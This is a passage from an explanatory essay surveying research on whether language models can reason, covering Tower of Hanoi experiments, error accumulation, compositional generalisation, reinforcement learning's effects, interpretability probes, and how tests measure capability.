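The objection about length is much weaker. The solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the budget. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit and suggests that they stopped early without being forced to. Stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, but the Apple team found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require.

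The program test changes the task. Apple tested whether a model can carry out the method by hand, while writing a famous ten-line program shows only that the model knows the method or remembers the program. Lawsen also ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The Apple team defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where a teacher who sets an integral already has the answer and wants to see whether the student can find it. The ban is reasonable for testing a model working alone.

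Lawsen points out that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard. Others replied that people also make mistakes on tall towers, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects that defence. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study was a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

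### When mistakes breed mistakes

Both sides were arguing about planning and execution at once. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving models a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words determine exactly what the model must do, so any failure is one of execution.

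With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a steady error rate of 1%, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, but the error rate rose as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models' earlier mistakes were causing later ones, so they tested this by altering the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was much higher. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more often the model got the new turn wrong. This is consistent with pretraining, since a text full of arithmetic errors is likely to continue with more of them. Very large models stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the record had no errors, but they too became less accurate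 when it had many.

The assumption of independent errors is therefore false for these models. Their errors accumulate faster than LeCun's formula predicts, which strengthens his case.

When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, however, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason they give is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly. Another is that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, and the remaining thinking did not refer back to old answers. Deleting the history also helped models without thinking, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

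The last experiment measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | At most 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's errors were evenly spread, its result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, which is the bottom row of the error-rate table. OpenAI achieved that result without redesigning the network in the way LeCun thought necessary. Sinha and colleagues emphasise that, by the same formula, small improvements make a large difference when a model is already accurate. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step lets the model manage tasks ten times as long.

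Adding up numbers, however, is an easy kind of long task because the order of the additions doesn't matter. A model can split the list into parts and doesn't have to carry one exact state through every step. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### A million moves without an error

Two months later, a team from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap non-reasoning model, and built their error correction around it.

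Each call asks the model for one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software passes that position to the next call. No prompt includes the long history, so earlier mistakes can't affect the model in the way Sinha and colleagues described.

The system asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that the model is right with probability p and that all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. An answer that has to lead by k votes is then correct with probability

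pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If the error rate is 1 in 1,000 per move and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is then about 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

This shows how much computation is needed for the error correction that LeCun's argument leaves out. At this error rate, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes it possible to complete a task about a thousand times longer. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n, and the total computation grows with n·log n. Voting on longer stretches of the solution works far less well, because two attempts at a long stretch rarely match in every move.

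Voting fails if the model tends to make the same mistake on every attempt. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong both times. Some errors did cluster in the full run, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced such clusters by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and the model had often got stuck in a loop.

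Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, so their result is about execution, not planning. It also belongs to the whole system, not to gpt-4.1-mini alone. The network in that system is an ordinary transformer that produces one token at a time, although a critic could call the voting software around it a redesign. The transformer's errors do not have to accumulate if something checks each step.

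*LEAD* (2026), a study of Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, calls the one-step-per-call approach atomic decomposition. It likewise gives each call only the current state, to keep old errors out of the context. But a call that sees only the current state can't tell that an earlier call got it wrong, so each error has to be caught immediately. Many real tasks also don't divide into steps small enough to vote on.

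### A horizon of twenty or thirty steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for a limit in the architecture. In its main test, the model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Any sequence of swaps that works counts as correct. A puzzle's difficulty, or depth, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

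GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and less than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues define a model's horizon as the depth at which its accuracy falls to 50%. The twelve models tested had horizons between 19 and 31. The newest, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 27, and o3-mini had the highest.

To explain the curve, they assume that the error rate rises steadily along the chain. For GPT-4o, it starts at 2% per step and increases by 0.1 percentage points with each further step, so the chance of getting through d steps without an error is at most about

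exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²).

The probability of success falls to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would fall to one half at about 35 steps. By the formula, GPT-4o can complete only two or three steps with 95% reliability.

Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which they think spreads more thinly as the text grows. In their tests on the deeper puzzles, encouraging the models to reason longer raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and telling them the minimum number of swaps raised it by four to seven. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions added 0.9 points. Access to an exact solver raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%. They conclude that the architecture imposes a limit and that models should use tools for such tasks.

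The practical advice is sound, at least for the models they tested, but the evidence for an architectural ceiling is weak. Their theorem about attention gives a capacity far above what the task needs. They estimate roughly 18,000 bits for GPT-4o, and 44 bits are enough to specify any order of 16 items. They acknowledge that this capacity is not what limits the models. The growing spread of attention they measured would account for only about a tenth of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to a second effect, which they did not measure separately. The fine-tuning experiment used a single small model, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons are lower bounds.

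The small transformers that He and colleagues trained on the five-cup problem are a counterexample to a general ceiling at about 30 steps. They followed 128 rearrangements without an error when they wrote out each step. Five cups are easier to track than 16 items, but these networks had the same basic design as the twelve models that Guo and colleagues tested and were much smaller. The horizon measured in those models therefore seems to reflect how companies had trained them more than a limit on what transformers can do.

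When a model uses a solver, the solver finds the whole answer, and the model only has to pass in the puzzle and copy out the result. The higher scores with tools show how useful it is to delegate the task, but they do not show that the model reasons better.

Other studies from 2026 extend Apple's experiments to newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles. Its description of Tower of Hanoi is much like Apple's, with local errors compounding until performance collapses sharply. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World problems and maintains its performance when the problem is disguised. In its thinking, the model lists which blocks have to come off before others can move, then deals with them in order.

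Unlike in Apple's study, Gemini's use of thinking tokens also rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan, with no sign of a drop as the problems got harder. The two studies used different sets of problems, so Gemini might still collapse on larger ones. But the drop now looks specific to the models Apple tested in 2025 and not a general property of models that write one token at a time. Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro are themselves well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

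## Whether models only recombine their training text

The limit of twenty or thirty steps seems to come largely from how companies trained those models. Another argument against machine reasoning is that a model stores fragments of its training text and can only combine them in familiar ways.

A model does not work by looking up whole answers, because there are too many possible prompts to store an answer for each, as with Block's table. It may well build its answers from pieces of its training text, but mathematicians also build new proofs from known steps. The claim worth testing is that a model succeeds only when its training text contained the same combination of pieces, or a very similar one.

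### Systematic thought and stochastic parrots

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by supposing that the mind builds thoughts out of separate symbols according to rules, so the same symbols and rules produce both thoughts. They argued that a neural network learns from how often things occur together, and that this doesn't ensure that a network able to handle one of the two thoughts can handle the other.

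Millière and Buckner describe Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either neural networks lack this kind of structure and so can't account for systematic thought, or they have it and are just one way of building a symbol system. The second possibility is a problem for anyone who hoped that networks would offer a new theory of the mind, but it isn't an objection to machine reasoning, because a network that ran a symbol system would have what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought reasoning required.

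The best-known modern version of the complaint is from 2021. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely the forms are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later commentary on the phrase, Bender also called such a system a "synthetic text extruding machine".

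The part about meaning is close to Searle's argument and doesn't predict that a model will fail at anything. The part about stitching, however, suggests that models will fail when a problem calls for a combination that was not in their training data.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give a simple counterexample to the crudest form of the claim that models only recombine their training text. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model answers 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must be using the rule behind the examples, which is to add the numbers and then add 1. The likeliest continuation of the whole prompt is indeed 12, but the network can only give 12 a high probability if it extracts the rule from the examples.

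Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues think models extrapolate from their training data and that the prompt determines which data they extrapolate from. They don't conclude that models reason as people do. Part of their evidence comes from Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. In one study, GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 78% for people without special training. When the experimenters replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words, GPT-4 solved none of the problems, or 2% if the prompt contained an example. GPT-4 therefore seems to have depended on familiar wording. Not all language models share this weakness, since Gemini 3.0 Pro did as well on disguised problems as on ordinary ones in the 2026 planning study.

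### How training changed the results on SCAN

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed an experiment to test neural networks for systematic thought. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs simple commands with the actions they stand for, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. A network trains on some of the commands and is then tested on new ones. For example, it may have to work out "jump twice" after learning "jump" by itself and "twice" with other verbs. Because the language is artificial, researchers know exactly which combinations the network has seen. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can almost never be sure of this with a model trained on much of the internet.

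Neural networks at first did much worse on the new commands in SCAN than on the ones they had trained on. Many transformers have since scored well or perfectly on SCAN and similar tests. Some had modified architectures, and others trained on extra examples that made the structure of the language clearer.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni's own solution used a standard transformer and changed only the training. Their method, meta-learning, trains a network on many different small tasks instead of a single large one. Memorising the answers to one task helps little with the next, so the training rewards learning how to do a new task from a few examples. The trained network generalised systematically, and both its accuracy and its mistakes resembled those of people.

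The result refutes the claim that networks of this kind can't combine familiar parts systematically. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the architecture doesn't guarantee this ability, because similar networks failed after ordinary training. We also can't tell from the behaviour how the network combines the parts. According to Millière and Buckner, it might have built something like a symbol system, or it might combine continuous vectors in a way that has no counterpart in the classical theory.

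### Fragments of multiplication

Long multiplication is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule or many separate cases, because the rule is short and the number of cases is enormous. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing any two adjacent ones. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time.

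To rule out a lack of training as the cause, the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Neither training it to write out its working nor continuing the training long after its accuracy had levelled off changed this. This extended training cost $50,000 for the version without written steps and $40,000 for the version with them.

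Dziri and colleagues then represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. For each intermediate result, they counted how often the complete series of steps leading to it appeared in the training data. These matches were much more common in problems the models got right than in those they got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments from their training data rather than applying the rule for multiplication.

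Two other findings support this. First, the models learned that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and that the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. These shortcuts explain why many wrong answers were partly right. Second, for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data for that test, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products during pretraining.

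This is good evidence that these models relied heavily on matching. The correlation is less conclusive than the mistakes in the working, because practice on a fragment would also help a model that was gradually learning the rule. Dziri and colleagues suggest the weakness may be fundamental to transformers, but their experiments don't support that. Multiplication is in TC0, so a network of fixed depth could do it with the right weights. The three models also predate the use of reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought. Dziri and colleagues invited researchers with larger budgets to extend the experiment.

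### Changed numbers and small kiwis

A model that has only memorised a test's questions should fail when the numbers change. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) using GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that changed the calculation, such as a discount for long phone calls.

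In a third variation, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, with the added clause "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models they tested.

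| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues read the results as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The results from changing only names and numbers are weak evidence for this. Even the small models kept most of their accuracy, which they could not have done by recalling answers. Most models did somewhat worse than on the original problems, perhaps because some of those had leaked into the training data. But critics have argued that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the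 critics' assumptions.

The extra clauses lowered accuracy far more in the small models. Adding two clauses to a problem cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than half but hardly lowered o1-preview's. If the drop came from a limit built into all transformers, it should also appear in better-trained ones.

The irrelevant clauses affected every model, including o1-preview. One problem gave the current prices of some school supplies and mentioned that "prices were 10% cheaper last year", and o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant clause didn't help most of them. They seem to have learned to use every number they are given, because nearly every number in a textbook problem is needed for the answer.

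But some of the problems are also poor tests. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The o1 models left out the donated items, which is wrong according to the official answer, but a person might well assume the condition was there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they wouldn't expect such variable results from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they report no results from schoolchildren.

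The newest models in the study date from 2024. AI systems have since proved new theorems, so the best of them are unlikely to have trouble with school problems just because the numbers are new. Irrelevant clauses may still mislead them, because recognizing that a clause is irrelevant depends on judging what the questioner wants as well as on mathematical skill.

### Two operations on four letters

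In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) went back to artificial data to control everything a model had seen. They trained small transformers from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

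The models got every problem right when the test used combinations of operations they had trained on. Models trained on three of the four possible combinations got only 0.01% right on the fourth, and they got none right when the test included an operation absent from their training. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to bring the length back to four.

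Some failures affected only the written steps or only the answer. Models that had learned to replace letters and then rotate the string were tested on the two operations in reverse order. They always wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. On the missing fourth combination, they wrote the right steps but nearly always gave a wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. They also offer a theorem. If B is the largest possible error on a problem, and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

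average test error ≤ average training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n),

where n is the number of training examples. But this is an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that a model must fail on unfamiliar problems. It holds equally for a model that has learned the rule perfectly. And if the test problems have nothing in common with the training problems, Δ is 1, and the theorem says only that the error is no more than about twice the largest possible error.

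The experiments are more informative than the theorem, but these models were trained on only two operations. Three examples of how to combine them are a poor basis for learning to combine operations in general. Lake and Baroni's network, which was trained on many different tasks, did learn to do this. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models quickly learned a new combination when it made up only about 0.015% of the further training data. They take this as a sign that the models depend heavily on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the models already had most of what they needed.

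They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. They hold that success depends on how close a problem is to the training data, not on "model architecture or scale". If they are right, the architecture doesn't cause the failures, and different training should fix them.

### More combinations than the text could contain

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can combine skills in new ways. It picks several skills at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or making a particular kind of argument, and asks a model to write a text that shows all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. Yu and colleagues argue that many of these combinations were probably not in its training text, which would make it more than a stochastic parrot.

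A rough count shows how the argument works. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from a list of 100. Pairing each choice with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion different writing assignments. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining data would fill about 151 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Suppose each skill and each topic occurs independently in 1% of passages. A given assignment would then match 0.15 passages on average, and about 86% of the assignments would match none.

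This estimate depends heavily on how common the skills are. If each one occurred in 2% of passages instead, the average would rise to nearly five passages per assignment, and almost every combination would have an example. But each further skill would divide that average by 50, so with six skills it would be about 0.1, and most combinations would again have no example. The argument is therefore stronger for rare skills and long lists than for five common skills.

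If the estimate is roughly right, a model that succeeds on most assignments can't rely on having seen each combination before. This needn't conflict with the failures in multiplication, because a slightly clumsy text can still show all five skills, while a single wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication problem wrong.

### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these experiments concern what models learn from examples. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, so it could produce methods that weren't in any training text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility using pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

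Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 72%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only eight.

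Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The team read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was valid from start to finish. The base model also gave a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, though the team checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, made a model more likely to find solutions it could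 already produce, but often left it unable to find some of the others. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Later studies found that reinforcement learning can do more than this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems became unsolvable. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion weights, reports that the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems most at risk are those the base model rarely solves, and proposes keeping the model's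 original behaviour on them.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it begins. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning that began partway through pretraining raised the number of problems the model solved within 32 attempts. When the model had first been trained on written solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised only its single-attempt accuracy.

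*Select and Improve* (2026) asks whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. The researchers took a model that could already do two kinds of short calculation and trained it on problems that chained three to five of them together. It improved only if its earlier training had included some problems with two calculations in a row. As with SCAN, the model needed some practice with short combinations before it could manage longer ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension between the two findings and suggests that the answer depends on the setting.

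Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability as everything it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. But a transformer gives every token a nonzero probability, so by this definition it can produce any answer that fits in its context window, unless the software cuts off improbable tokens. Yue and colleagues consider a similar objection, that random typing would also eventually produce a correct answer, and reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

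But when the number of attempts is limited, the result depends on the length of the solution. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%. On a problem with 50 steps, the base model would have about a 99.5% chance of at least one correct solution in 1,024 attempts, so the training would seem only to have made it more reliable. With 100 steps, that chance would be less than 3%, while the trained model would succeed 37% of the time on a single attempt, so the same training would seem to have added a new ability.

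Neither side's results support the claim that models can only repeat familiar combinations. If reinforcement learning adds new methods, the model has gone beyond its training text. If it only brings out what was already there, the base model could already produce valid solutions to hard problems, which is also evidence against the claim unless those solutions had leaked into the training text.

### Computation and lookup inside a network

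Researchers can test more directly whether a model has stored an answer or is working it out by interfering with the network while it runs. Lindsey and colleagues did this in the Dallas experiment, when they replaced the representation of Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku with that of California. If the model had only stored the full question about Dallas with its answer, there would have been no separate representation of Texas to replace. Instead, part of the network took whichever state it received and produced that state's capital. The facts about both states came from the training text, but the network combined them in a way that also worked for an input the experimenters had chosen. This is a very small example of the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked.

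Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with rhymes gives a different kind of evidence. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line, which it ended with "rabbit". They found that patterns for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

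The researchers then changed these patterns. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they switched on patterns for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although the word doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The model may have learned from its training text that "rabbit" goes with "grab it", but it is unlikely to have stored a couplet with this first line and a second line ending in "green". It seems to have chosen the final word in advance and built the rest of the line to reach it, even though it produces only one token at a time.

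These experiments cover very little of what language models do. They used one small model from October 2024 and a few short prompts, chosen from the minority on which the tracing method worked well. Each trace also follows a single pass, while a reasoning model may need tens of thousands of passes to solve a hard problem. The interventions show that a network can compute an answer from parts, but not how often it does so. Even in the Dallas example, a direct shortcut was also active.

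## What a test can show about a capability

Few researchers can look inside a network as Lindsey and colleagues did. Most evidence about language models comes from giving them problems and marking the answers, and the first standard reply to the critics relies on it:

1. If the critic's premises are true, no system of this design can do X.
2. A system of this design has done X.
3. Therefore at least one of the critic's premises is false.

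The small transformers that tracked five cups refuted a general ceiling of about 30 steps in this way.

However, the argument does not work against a critic who defines reasoning by process and never predicted that a model would get anything wrong. The system that succeeds must also have the design in question. For example, a model that multiplies with a calculator is not a counterexample to a theorem about what a model can compute in a single pass. And the system must actually have done X, which can be hard to establish.

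### Kevin and the Ming vases

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One vase is a poor test, because he could be right by luck or wrong because the light is bad. Even a long run of correct answers could be misleading, because he might have memorised which of these vases are fake, or he might be picking out the worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries.

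Their definition is meant to deal with all of this. A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which requires no will or intention. One test is to change the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to always output 57 gets 23 + 34 right, but it also answers 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

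The background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and even the way the software splits the text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin define the model as the network alone, but they would treat sufficiently elaborate software around it as part of a new model.

Harding and Sharadin's definition is less clear about wording. A tester may choose a prompt that suits the model, since prompts are background conditions. But wording is also an irrelevant detail that shouldn't affect a model that is really trying to add. If a model solves a problem in one phrasing and fails in another, whether it counts as capable can depend on which of these the tester takes the change in phrasing to be. Harding and Sharadin narrow the problem by counting only changes that the model would meet in use, but they admit that it can be hard to say which changes are relevant.

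### Why failure proves less than success

A genuine success shows that a system can do something under the conditions of the test. A failure may have a cause other than a lack of the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable generation, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

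Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour that shows it imperfectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Noam Chomsky's work in 1965 and applies it to models, whose performance can depend on the format of the prompt or a limit on the length of the answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls it "auxiliary oversight" to mistake every failure for a lack of competence. Its human example is a student who knows the material but is too nervous to show it in the exam.

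Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, which presumably don't make mistakes out of nervousness. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself argues that a model may have the relevant information in its probabilities but fail to use it when a prompt asks a question about language. For example, a model might give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", yet answer wrongly when asked which version is grammatical. It would be odd to conclude from the wrong answer that the model had learned nothing about subject-verb agreement.

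Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model does its best, and it can greatly change the model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI ran the same model with two settings that kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of cutting it off, and reported a score of 38.3%.

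### One success, seven in ten and none in a hundred

A success is weak evidence of a capability if luck could explain it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. Given long enough, it would write a correct answer to any question, but it would be silly to credit it with the ability to do so. Its chance of choosing the right option from four would be 1 in 4. With a vocabulary the size of K2-Horizon's, its chance of producing a particular 1,000-token proof would be about 1 in 10⁵³⁹⁹. Luck could therefore plausibly explain one correct multiple-choice answer, but not a long, correct proof.

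Small tests measure a model's success rate imprecisely. If a model solves a problem in seven of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. With 700 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to about 67% to 73%. Even 100 failures in a row don't prove that the rate is zero, because a model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20.

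Whether a 3% success rate is useful depends on what happens to the failures. If a program like Lean checks each proof, a model that succeeds 3% of the time needs about 33 attempts on average, and nobody has to read the failed ones. But a model that recommended the right drug dose 3% of the time would be useless and dangerous.

An average score can hide the difference between capability and reliability. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. It might have a 70% chance on every question, or it might always solve 70 of them and never the other 30. Running the test again would help to distinguish these cases, because about 42 answers would change between right and wrong in the first case and none in the second.

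Harding and Sharadin include reliability in their definition of capability, but they let the required level vary. A single instance of hate speech, for example, may be enough to worry about. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the choice of level explicit by setting two thresholds for a model's chance of success on a task. Below the lower threshold the chance is effectively zero, and above the upper one the model solves the task reliably. Tasks between the two are at the edge of what the model has learned, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. People still have to choose the upper threshold, so they can agree on every result and disagree about whether the model "can" do the task.

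### When a correct answer misleads

The most obvious danger is contamination, the presence of the test's questions or answers in the training data. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so high scores on it were weak evidence of causal reasoning. To avoid contamination, researchers can change the numbers in existing questions, as in GSM-Symbolic, write new questions, or keep some secret. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, keeps a hidden set of games for this reason. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company Poetiq noted that many models do much worse on ARC tasks with restricted access than on the public ones. Research problems with no published answer, such as those of the First Proof project, offer stronger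 protection.

A second danger is that a test scores only the final answer. Dziri and colleagues found many correct products with mistakes in the working, which such a test would have missed. Training that rewards only correct outcomes has the same problem, as a researcher named Zhu points out in IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*. Where the steps matter, someone has to read them or run them through a proof checker. This can show that the written argument is sound, but finding out whether the argument produced the answer requires experiments that alter the steps or the network.

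A test can measure something other than what its name suggests. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Researchers found that three crude rules explained most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples where these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did much worse. Researchers can check for any suspected shortcut this way, by finding cases where the shortcut and the real ability lead to different answers.

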